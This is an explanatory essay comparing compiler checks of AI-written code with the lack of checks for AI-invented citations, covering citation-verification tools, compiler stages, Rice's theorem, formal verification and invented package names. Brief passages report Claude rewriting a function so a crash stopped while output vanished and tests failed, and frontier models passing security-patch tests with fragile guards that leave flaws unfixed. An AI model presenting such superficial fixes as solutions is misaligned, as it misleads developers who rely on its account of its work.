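# Why code can be checked by a compiler and citations cannot: the limits of an analogy for AI-generated text

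## The compiler analogy and what it claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent things when they write code or prose. In code, the invention may be a function or a whole software library, while in scholarly and legal prose it is often a reference to an article or a court case. Output that includes something nonexistent or untrue is usually called a hallucination. People often argue that hallucinations do little harm in code, because a program that depends on something nonexistent will fail, while prose has no comparable safeguard. This raises the hope that a similar tool could expose invented facts in ordinary text, especially invented citations.

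Suppose a researcher writing up a survey asks a model for help, and the model returns a few lines of JavaScript and a sentence for the paper's introduction. The code calls `flatten()` to turn a nested list of responses into a flat one, but the JavaScript method (a built-in operation) that does this is called `flat()`. The vibecodewiki guide to AI-assisted programming uses this pair to illustrate how models mix up similar names. The sentence for the introduction cites a 2021 journal article that does not exist, with two authors, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. The researcher pastes in both the code and the sentence without looking closely at either.

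The program stops when it reaches the faulty line, with a message that `responses.flatten` is not a function, and produces no results until somebody repairs it. No such error stops the reference, which goes through formatting, submission and quite possibly peer review, and then into print. Nature (2026) reported that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation crediting him with a *Nature* paper he had never published. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted online without formal publication, but the DOI did not lead to the preprint. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large study of non-existent citations, found that 85.3% of those in preprints survived into the published record, and that a growing number of non-existent works already appear in the reference lists of other papers.

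### Willison's argument

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison drew this contrast early, in *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* (Willison, 2023). He wrote that an invented method makes code useless, so one would expect hallucination to be especially bad in code, but anyone can find the error by running it. He wished for a way to check facts in natural language that would be equivalent to Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that runs the code the model writes. He made the full argument in March 2025 in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025), which responded to developers who had lost confidence in the tools after encountering an invented method. There he uses "hallucination" only for invented facts and for code references to things that do not exist, and treats ordinary bugs separately.

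Willison's argument starts from what happens when code runs. A computer has to find a method before it can carry out a call to it, so a call to an invented method produces an error even if nobody suspected a problem. This happens only if the faulty line runs. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable form and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, can catch some invented calls earlier. So can a type checker, which rejects operations on the wrong kind of value. Plain JavaScript has neither safeguard, so an invented method in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. Later in the same post, Willison mentions how often he has regretted trusting branches he had never run.

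The next premise is that the error is easy to act on. The message names the missing method, so a developer can fix the call or paste the message back to the model for another try. Coding agents, which are language models that write and execute code in a loop, do this without a human. In a later guide, *Agentic manual testing*, Willison says the defining characteristic of a coding agent is that it can run the code it writes.

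Prose has no such automatic check. Readers need a critical eye and some skill at fact-checking to notice that a confident sentence is wrong, and a citation can persuade them even if they never look it up. The comparison depends on this difference, which is why Willison ranks invented methods as the least harmful hallucinations a model can produce.

Willison thinks the real risk of AI-written code is the mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches at once, and he says these happen all the time. Fixing the survey example could easily introduce one. Replacing `flatten()` with the real method `flat()` gets rid of the error, but `flat()` removes only one level of nesting by default. If the responses are nested two levels deep, the program runs without an error and counts groups of responses as single responses. He recommends trying the code by hand and watching what it does, since neither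 careful reading nor a full set of automated tests proves that it does the right thing.

Other writers share the central observation, though some consider invented methods a more serious problem. *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports that hallucinations are easier to spot in code than in natural language, but it quotes Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, as saying that repairing generated code can take a developer longer than writing it by hand. He says companies with private code suffer most because the models have never seen it. Willison's tips include choosing long-established libraries and giving the model example code, which suggests that the error is a small nuisance mainly when the model has already seen the relevant material.

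### Krycho's reply

A week after Willison's March 2025 post, the software developer Chris Krycho replied with *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (2025). He grants Willison's premises for the sake of argument but defends the developers whose confidence collapsed. Whether a method exists is about the most basic fact about a piece of code, and a tool can check it without running the code. Krycho reasons that a model that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. An invented method is therefore a good reason to distrust the code around it, even if the method itself does little damage.

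The two positions are compatible. Willison is concerned with the harm an invented method causes, and Krycho with what it indicates about the rest of the output. But they diverge in practice when an agent corrects its own invented calls before anyone sees them, because this removes the warning Krycho values along with errors that do little harm.

People who run conferences and archives have applied Krycho's inference to citations. In May 2026 arXiv, where many scientists post preprints, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, such as hallucinated references. The Next Web quoted Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, as saying that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper." The Association for Computational Linguistics announced that it had rejected over 100 papers already accepted for its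 2026 conference, saying that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document.

The board of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was more cautious. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported that the company GPTZero had found hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers from the 2025 meeting. Each paper had passed three or more reviewers. The board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it only to format the entry.

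There is some evidence that bad references cluster in the same papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers about AI, found 13 fabricated references, 11 of them in just two papers. One of those two also had the most errors in bibliographic details, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work. The second paper has 336 references, however, so it had more chances than most for errors of every kind. The audit also compared references only with other references, so a bad reference is good reason to check the rest of the list but much weaker reason to doubt an experiment that the authors ran themselves.

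Krycho adds in a footnote that "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests that a model does something different when it is wrong. That is right about the mechanism, because the model produces `flat()` and `flatten()` by the same process of predicting likely text. The word describes a mismatch between the output and the world, so somebody has to check the output against something outside the model before applying it.

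### "Code has compilers. Law has opinions."

The analogy spread to law after lawyers filed briefs citing invented precedents. In *From Vibes to Verification*, Gorissen contrasts code, which has compilers, with law, which has opinions. Gorissen goes further than Willison, arguing that compilers both catch models' errors and explain why models became good at programming, since models could learn from compiler feedback billions of times. Contract clauses and compliance assessments provide no such feedback. Gorissen worries less about invented cases than about clauses that are almost right but leave a loophole.

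Gorissen's company, Legalese, promotes a programming language called L4 as a remedy. People can use it to write rules as executable code. In one of its examples, a person is eligible for benefits if they are a citizen, have resided for at least five years and have not been disqualified. Given the facts about a person, the program returns yes or no and shows which conditions were met. This improves consistency, but the program can't check whether the statute says five years or whether the person has in fact lived there that long. It also wouldn't expose an invented precedent, because that requires a library of court decisions. Gorissen also overstates what compilers do when he writes that a compiler tells a programmer unambiguously whether code works. Willison's warning that code can run and still contain mistakes is more accurate.

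### A different claim: the model as compiler

In Willison's argument, the compiler checks what the model has written. A separate debate treats the model itself as the compiler, translating English into working software as older compilers translate programming languages into machine instructions. The blog post *LLMs are compilers* predicted that models would eventually become reliable enough to do this. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, expects programmers to stop inspecting generated code, much as most of them stopped inspecting machine-level code once they trusted their tools.

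*I still care about the code* (2025), an essay in a series by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, rejects the comparison because a compiler takes structured input and gives repeatable output, and a language model does neither. Eline (2026) also objects to it in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*. He points out that ordinary compilers have bugs too, but engineers can trace a bug to a particular place in the compiler's code, fix it and add a test so that it does not return. Nobody can yet do that with the learned numbers inside a language model.

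Settling that dispute would still leave the question of how to check what a model generates. Dash's own scheme requires tests of the generated code, some of them done by a named and accountable person. A model could become excellent at translating English into software and still cite articles that don't exist.

### Five questions about one citation

Checking whether a sentence with a citation "works" takes at least five tests, though Willison's "run the code, see if it works" sounds like a single one. An example is a sentence in a medical paper, "Half of the participants reported side effects", that cites a drug trial.

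| Question | What a checker needs | How the sentence could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reference well formed? | The paper itself | The sentence points to entry 12 in a list of 11 |
| Does the cited work exist? | A reference database | Nobody ever published such a trial |
| Does the reference describe it correctly? | The database record of that work | The trial is real, but the reference gives the wrong authors |
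| Does the work support the sentence? | The text of the cited work | The trial report gives 30% |
| Is the sentence true? | Evidence beyond the cited work | The report does say half, but the investigators miscounted |

A citation's form is the easiest part to test and the least informative. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that scans manuscripts for faults and, without a network connection, finds citations that point to missing entries. Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote format references but, as *citecheck* (2026) notes, do not compare them with outside records. The invented article in the survey example would pass a check of form because its authors, volume and page numbers are all in place.

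To find out whether a cited work exists, a checker needs a reference database, an outside collection of records such as Crossref or OpenAlex for scholarly publications, or a case-law library for court decisions. *RefVerifier* (2026), a manuscript-checking tool, searches several of these databases and sorts references into validated, suspicious and "unvalidatable". The last label is for items such as unpublished manuscripts, which can exist without having a record.

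*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details. This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because models also combine pieces of several real works into one reference, and researchers draw the line in different places. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a plausible reference as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential fields: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. Read literally, this definition includes a reference to a real paper with one invented co-author. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, requires verifiably fabricated information and excuses an entry that merely omits some authors, if the rest is correct and a reader can identify the work.

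A test of description also depends on having found the right record. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) assigns a major error when, among other things, the publication years differ by more than one or the identifiers conflict. The study warns that, for a reference it could not verify, this label may only mean that the software compared the reference with the wrong record. Most tools combine the test of whether the cited work exists with the test of whether the reference describes it correctly, and the term *existence check* covers both.

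A *support check* tests whether the work says what the author cites it for, so a person or program has to read the work. The example of 30% becoming half follows one in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which sorts such errors into nine categories. Some are obvious, such as a changed number, but others take more judgement, as when a finding about Twitter becomes a claim about all social media, or when a source supports only part of a sentence.

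A claim can be false even when its citation reports the source accurately. The cited trial may have been badly run, or its journal may have retracted it, and Samsonau points out that a model writing a citation has no access to the work's retraction status. His program therefore looks up each DOI in a database of more than 60,000 retractions, which can catch known failures but not errors that nobody has noticed yet. A model can also cite a non-existent trial for a figure that several real trials support, in which case the claim is true although the reference is fabricated.

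## What a compiler checks and what it leaves unchecked

A program must pass several separate checks in a typical compiler before it runs. Parsing works out the program's structure, name resolution finds what each name refers to, and type checking confirms that every operation suits the values it will receive. The Java function below should return the mean of a list of survey scores, but it has four faults.

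```java
static double mean(List<Integer> scores {
    double total = "0";
    for (int s : scores) {
        total = total + s;
    }
    int n = scores.length();
    return total / (n + 1);
}
```

The first line lacks a closing bracket after `scores`. The quotation marks on the next line make `"0"` text, but the sum has to start from a number. Java's lists have no `length()` method and use `size()` instead. The last line divides by one more than the number of scores.

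### Parsing, name resolution and type checking

Parsing turns the program's text into a tree that shows which parts belong together. This stage applies the language's grammar, which requires a closing bracket after a method's list of inputs. The first line breaks that rule, so the compiler stops with a syntax error that gives the line and the symbols the grammar allows there. It doesn't report the other faults yet because the later stages need the tree.

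Once somebody adds the bracket, name resolution can begin. The compiler checks that every name in the tree matches a declaration in the program or in the libraries the program uses. The variables `total`, `s`, `n` and `scores` all do. For a method, the compiler also has to know what kind of object is before the dot, so in practice it resolves names alongside type checking. Here `scores` is a list, so the compiler goes through the methods that Java's library declares for lists, finds no `length()`, and reports that it cannot find the symbol. A model could easily make this mistake, since pieces of text in Java do have a `length()` method.

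In type checking, each value in the same tree has a type, such as "decimal number" or "text", and the compiler checks that each assignment, operation and call receives types the language allows there. The second line puts text into a variable meant for a decimal number, so the compiler reports incompatible types. Some systems already apply such rules while the model is writing.

With those three repairs the function compiles, but for the scores 4 and 5 it returns 3 instead of 4.5. The compiler accepts the formula because dividing one number by another is legal Java. It treats the name `mean` as an arbitrary label, so it has nothing to check the formula against.

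The compiler is reliable on the other three faults because a published definition fixes Java's grammar and its rules for names and types, and because everything those rules refer to is in the program or its declared libraries. A library is a complete list of its own methods. If the declaration of a list doesn't include `length()`, that method does not exist for this program, whatever other libraries contain. Checking the names of the libraries themselves, however, depends on an outside list. Reference databases do not list all the scholarly literature, so a paper missing from them may still exist, which is why a tool like RefVerifier needs the label "unvalidatable".

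### The same faults in Python

Python does much less of this work in advance.

```python
def mean(scores:
    total = "0"
    for s in scores:
        total = total + s
    n = scores.length()
    return total / (n + 1)
```

Python parses a whole file before it runs any of it, so the missing bracket stops the program at once. Once the bracket is fixed, Python accepts the function's definition. The next fault appears only when the function is called, for example with `mean([4, 5])`. The error points to the fourth line, where Python tries to add a number to text, although the mistake is on the second. Once that is fixed, the call to `length()` fails. With only the last fault left, the function returns 3 again.

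| Fault | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Parsing, before the program runs | Parsing, before the program runs |
| Invented method `length()` | Name resolution, before the program runs | When the line runs |
| Text in place of a number | Type checking, before the program runs | When the program adds a score to it |
| Division by `n + 1` | Not caught | Not caught |

Developers can add separate checkers to Python. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI-written code. The program parses the code without running it, loads each library the code imports, and checks every call against a list of the library's public functions. When it finds an unknown function, it replaces the name with the one spelled most like it. It was tested on 200 short Python samples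 that GPT-5 had written for five popular libraries, 161 of them faulty and 39 clean. Of the 161 faulty samples, it flagged 141 (87.6%) and repaired 124 (77.0%). It flagged none of the clean ones.

The paper's leading example is an invented parameter, an option that a real function does not have. It says such errors evade linters, which are tools that search code for likely mistakes without running it. But the samples hardly test this. Of the 161 faulty ones, 110 had a mistyped function name, such as `read_exel` for `read_excel`, and 48 lacked an import. The other three used a real function in the wrong context, and the program caught one of them. As the paper describes it, the list holds the names of functions and not their parameters. The program raised no false alarms on 39 clean samples, but with so few samples, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. In one failed repair,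 it corrected `np.arrya` to `np.array`, which exists, when the task called for `np.mean`. This removed the error message but left code that does the wrong thing.

### Which errors turn up in AI-written code

The largest count of such errors is in *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which covers 86,726 samples of AI-written code that either did not compile or failed while running. Seven models wrote the samples as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers left out interpreted languages such as Python because an undeclared variable, which stops a compiler, would show up there as a runtime error. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into categories. On 600 samples that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of error.

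| | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that did not compile | 9,953 | 6,996 | 12,304 | 23,416 |
| Samples that failed while running | 5,605 | 8,279 | 9,135 | 11,038 |
| Compilation errors: name not found | 73% | 30% | 65% | 29% |
| Compilation errors: incompatible types | 20% | 43% | 22% | 43% |
| Runtime errors: position outside a list or other structure | 60% | 46% | 51% | 28% |
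| Runtime errors: number too large for its type | 4% | 5% | 5% | 44% |

The percentages are for the plain prompt, without an instruction to reason step by step. "Name not found" combines four of the study's categories: missing imports, undeclared variables, undeclared functions, and fields or methods that do not exist. The last category is closest to the invented method in Willison's argument, and it makes up only 3% to 5% of compilation errors. Missing imports are far more common in C and C++, where even basic input and output must be explicitly included.

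Rust's large share of oversized numbers is mostly due to the language itself. In the mode programmers use for testing, a Rust program stops when a calculation exceeds the largest value its type can hold. Java, C and C++ programs usually continue with a wrong value. The same faulty logic can therefore crash in one language and go unnoticed in another. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, shows how easily models miss this kind of difference. An engineer at the company asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three gave the same obvious answer. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, while C doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows. Both versions are legal in their own language, so neither language's tools would report an error.

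Nogueira and colleagues also gave the models up to two further attempts after showing them what had gone wrong. When the error was a nonexistent field or method, it disappeared in 84% of cases, but the program passed all its tests in only 14% and compiled but was still wrong in the other 70%. For undeclared functions, the program passed in 8% of cases and compiled but was still wrong in 78%. Willison is right that such errors are easy to act on, but in this sample removing them seldom produced a working program. Runtime errors were harder to fix, and for the common types the code still failed to compile or run in 63% to 75% of cases.

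These figures don't measure how often AI-written code fails, because the study selected samples that did. The models are also old or small. Among the seven, the more recent GPT-oss:120b made 102 compilation errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for Qwen2.5:14b. Today's strongest models should do better still, and they usually have access to a compiler. Whichever model writes the code, the language's rules will still determine which mistakes become visible.

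### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a cleverer compiler would face a mathematical limit in catching the remaining faults. Henry Gordon Rice proved this limit in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

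No tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever call a method that doesn't exist. If you add a call to a missing method at the very end of a program that has no other such calls, the new program fails on that call exactly when the original would have finished. A tool that could always predict calls to missing methods could therefore determine whether any program will finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible, because someone could write a program that runs the tool on itself and then does the opposite of what the tool predicts.

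A checker for a property of this kind is *sound* if every program it accepts has the property, and *complete* if it accepts every program that has the property. (People who build bug-finding tools sometimes use the two words the other way round.) A checker that always stops and answers either "accept" or "reject" cannot be both, because it would then decide the property, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. It must therefore reject some good programs (false alarms) or accept some bad ones (false passes).

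Whether a program will ever call a missing method is undecidable, so Java's compiler just looks up whether the declared type of `scores` has a method called `length`. Java therefore rejects some harmless programs, such as one where the invalid call to `scores.length()` is in a branch that can never run. Python accepts that program, but it also accepts programs that crash when they reach a missing method, sometimes long after they start.

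A checker can also err only on the lenient side. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had models write ten programs for the same task and compared the outputs. If two programs give different results for the same input, at least one must be wrong. Let *E* be the chance that a generated program is wrong on a typical input, and *I* the chance that two independently generated programs disagree on it. A disagreement requires an error in the first program or in the second, so its probability cannot exceed the sum of the two chances of error:

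*I* ≤ 2*E*

Any disagreement therefore proves that *E* is above zero. Across 16 models and two standard sets of programming tasks, this method detected 69% and 66% of the cases in which a model's programs contained errors, with no false alarms. Using 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. The method misses mistakes that a model makes every time, because the programs then agree with each other, as they would if all ten divided by `n + 1`.

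The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that each input has exactly one right output. Given an empty list, the corrected Java version of `mean` divides zero by zero and returns a special value meaning "not a number", while the corrected Python version stops with an error. Either could be acceptable under the request to "return the mean of a list of survey scores".

### Tests as small specifications

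Checking whether a program is correct requires a specification, a statement of what the program should do. Most programmers write it as tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. Suppose a function that should average a list of scores divides the sum of two scores by three. A test that expects 4.5 for the scores 4 and 5 will expose the error, but a test that expects 0 for the scores 0 and 0 will not, because zero divided by three is still zero. A function that passes both tests may still be wrong for other lists, and correct code will fail a test whose expected value is wrong.

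The most basic specification is that a program should not crash, and Trail of Bits describes how a model can meet it without solving the problem. A developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a tool that looks for plagiarised code. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, rewrote the function and submitted a long explanation. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output, and the existing tests failed. The actual cause was that two of the developer's own files had names that differed only in capital letters, which the Mac's file system does not allow by default.

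Even code that passes more specific tests can still be faulty. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security flaws under varying conditions. Few patches blocked every known exploit without changing how the application behaved. Some passed the tests by adding a fragile guard but did not fix the underlying cause. The six flaws were chosen for their complexity, so the failure rate for everyday repairs may well be lower.

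Much of what software should do appears in no test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and observes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Unlike a compiler, a model can guess from the name `mean` what the function is for. That makes it useful for finding the wrong formula, but its answer is a judgement about what somebody intended, so it is less certain than a failed lookup.

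### Proofs and what they prove

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, a person or a model writes a specification in a logical language and a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic procedure that could decide for every program whether it meets such a specification, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs, which often take a great deal of work.

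Invented steps in such a proof do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Willison's argument applies more fully here because the checker tests the whole proof, not just the names in it. *VERINA* (2025), a set of tests for models that write verified code, includes an example of an invented name, in which OpenAI's o4-mini called a method `Int.xor` that does not exist in Lean 4, a language for programs and proofs.

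However, the checker cannot verify that the specification matches what its author meant. Another model in the *VERINA* examples had to state which inputs a program should accept. It required a number `k` to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, which wrongly excluded the case where the two are equal. A valid proof built on that condition would not cover the excluded case.

Sometimes the specification is nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An `ensures` clause in Dafny states what must be true of a method's result. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 programming tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples. But 94.7% of the accepted samples had no `ensures` clause, so the verifier had established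 properties such as termination, but nothing general about whether the result was right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a definition in the separate specification. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because a clause can be meaningful without such a reference. The example in the prompt, which the researchers copied from the original system, also had no `ensures` clause.

The same paper gives an example of a specification that is too weak. A method should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. The method returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and the verifier accepts it. The researchers' system requires a clause tied to the specification, yet on two sets of tasks in Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from faults in the tests or in the translation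 from Dafny to Rust, rather than from bad specifications.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Writing proofs used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started with a large collection of fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved. In the process, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overrun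 the memory set aside for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 fuzz-test programs. For every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing can show this only for the inputs it tries. However, the guarantee holds within a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and most computers have a different kind of processor. It also doesn't cover applications that use one of the libraries in a way that the test programs do not.

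The proofs also establish very little about whether the libraries give the right results. An image library that decoded every picture upside down without crashing could meet this specification. The limited specification probably also made it easy to extend the method to 123 libraries, because "does not crash" means the same for all of them and nobody had to write down what each one is for. Claude could use a description of the right result where one already existed. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

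Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes the specification and the choice of model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues suggest the same.

Some requirements are difficult to express in a programming language. Cryptographic code, for example, should run in constant time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret it handles. If a program compares a guessed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first difference, an attacker can time it and work out the password piece by piece. Yet the program gives correct answers and passes type checking. According to Trail of Bits, most languages give programmers no way to state that code must run in constant time. A compiler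 may therefore turn careful constant-time code into a faster version that leaks the secret, without violating the language definition. For a long time, developers had to write such code by hand in low-level machine instructions. Trail of Bits has since extended LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, so that compilers can preserve the constant-time property.

### Bugs in the compiler

A compiler is itself a program, and sometimes it has bugs. It may crash, or it may translate a correct program into machine code that does something else. Testers usually find these bugs by automatically generating huge numbers of test programs. They look for crashes, or they compile the same program with two compilers and compare the results, which works for the same reason as the comparison of AI-written programs above.

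Language models are now also used in this search. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, the part of Chrome that compiles and runs JavaScript. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system BigSleep found 45. Only a quarter of the specific bugs overlapped, but further experiments suggested that the overlap in what each tool could find was nearer 60%. The counts include only security flaws and cover all of V8, not just its compilers, so they do not measure how often a compiler mistranslates ordinary code.

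Researchers can also prove a compiler correct. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler whose proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Another approach is to prove things about the machine code the compiler produced, as Anthropic did. A reason to do the same on x86, the processor family in most PCs, is that the proof no longer depends on the compiler being free of bugs (Leip, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

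Checking a program always requires trusting some other software. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib with many generated inputs and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof had not covered the runtime.

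## Package names: where code also depends on an outside list

A library lists all of its own methods, but no program contains a list of all libraries. When AI-written code needs a library that isn't on the computer, someone has to download it by name as a *package*, a bundle of code that its author has published for others to install. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and most JavaScript packages from npm. Both are registries, lists that determine which package names are valid. Package names are the part of code most like citations, because they must match an entry in a collection outside both the program and the language.

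### From an import line to an installed package

Suppose a model writes a Python script that resizes photographs, and the script begins with `from PIL import Image`. Python looks for a module called `PIL` on the computer and stops with an error if there is none. The developer then has to install Pillow, the package that provides the module, by running `pip install Pillow`. According to pip's documentation, the installer fetches PyPI's page for that name, reads the list of files on it and downloads one. That file lists any other packages Pillow needs, and pip repeats the process for each. If PyPI has no page for a name, pip reports an error and installs nothing.

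Python's rules don't specify which list to use. PyPI is the default, as pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* explains, but a setting can point pip to a different index, such as a company's private one. The list also changes every day as people publish and remove packages. A command to install an invented package can therefore fail one day and succeed the next, even though nobody has changed the program or the language. By contrast, the invented call to `scores.length()` in the Java example fails every time until somebody changes Java's own library.

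The photograph script also shows that a package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that Pillow began as a modified copy of an older library, PIL, and kept PIL's import name so that existing programs would still work. Install names must be unique on an index, but several packages can provide the same import name, and PyPI does not enforce any connection between a package's install name and its import name. The guide warns against installing whatever name follows `import`, because that may fetch an unintended or malicious package.

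### Registries and records

A package name works on PyPI only if it is on PyPI's list, and publishing a package there adds its name. If a name is missing, nobody can install a package from PyPI under it, even if a program with that name exists on somebody's personal website.

If a package name is missing from a registry, that proves the installation command is wrong, at least for that registry on that day. Bibliographic databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex record works that exist independently of them, so a missing record is only evidence that a work does not exist, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the database covers the field.

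The DOI system is also a registry, but it lists DOIs rather than works. Looking up an unregistered DOI will show that it is invalid, but the work may still exist, because a model can attach an invented DOI to a real article. LaLIST's *global visibility of publications through digital object identifiers* (2023) notes that many works have no DOI. The International DOI Foundation, which runs the system, offers no central search across all DOIs, so a reference without a DOI cannot be looked up in a single list.

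A valid DOI doesn't prove that the reference is right either. The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a chapter of the DOI handbook, calls a DOI an "opaque string" and says that only the details its owner registered show what it identifies. The DOI in a reference might identify a different article, or something that isn't a publication at all. Pardalotus, a blog by a former Crossref developer, lists as a common mistake the belief that a DOI always identifies a scholarly work. One of the 12 current registration agencies assigns DOIs to "notable talent".

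### How often models invent package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large count of invented packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Code alone does not show for certain which packages it needs, so they collected the installation commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared these names with January 2024 copies of the PyPI and npm lists. On average, 5.2% of the package references from the commercial models (all versions of OpenAI's GPT) were invented, compared with 21.7% from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

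Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one. Confusion between languages also caused errors, as 8.7% of the Python inventions were the names of real JavaScript packages.

Such counts depend heavily on the list behind them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Without a correction for Python's standard library, the figure would have been 32.3%. Standard library modules come with Python and don't need to be installed from PyPI, so a simple comparison with PyPI's list counts many of them as invented.

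*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the 2024 study with the same prompts and five newer models, which produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. The first three versions of the paper compared the package names with fixed lists from 2025. A revision in November 2026 replaced those lists with live checks and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
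|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in the first column and the best in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of its package references, so the best rate has barely changed in two years. The gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model in the group.

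For the live check, Churilov looked up each name in two independent ways, using two separate interfaces to PyPI for Python, and npm and a package database called deps.dev for JavaScript. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed, Churilov classed the name as unknown. Churilov also compared the date of each existing package with the time of the model's response, and still counted a name as invented if somebody had registered it after the model wrote it.

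The revision also changed the number of names that all five models invented. Earlier versions reported 127, although the stored data gave 139. Of those, 26 were import names that had been wrongly counted as package names. The models had used them only in correct import statements, like `PIL` in the photograph script. Churilov removed such a name only if no model had also given it in an installation command, since that command would fetch whatever package had exactly that name. Nine more names were dropped, mostly because the package already existed or its status was unclear. That left 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm.

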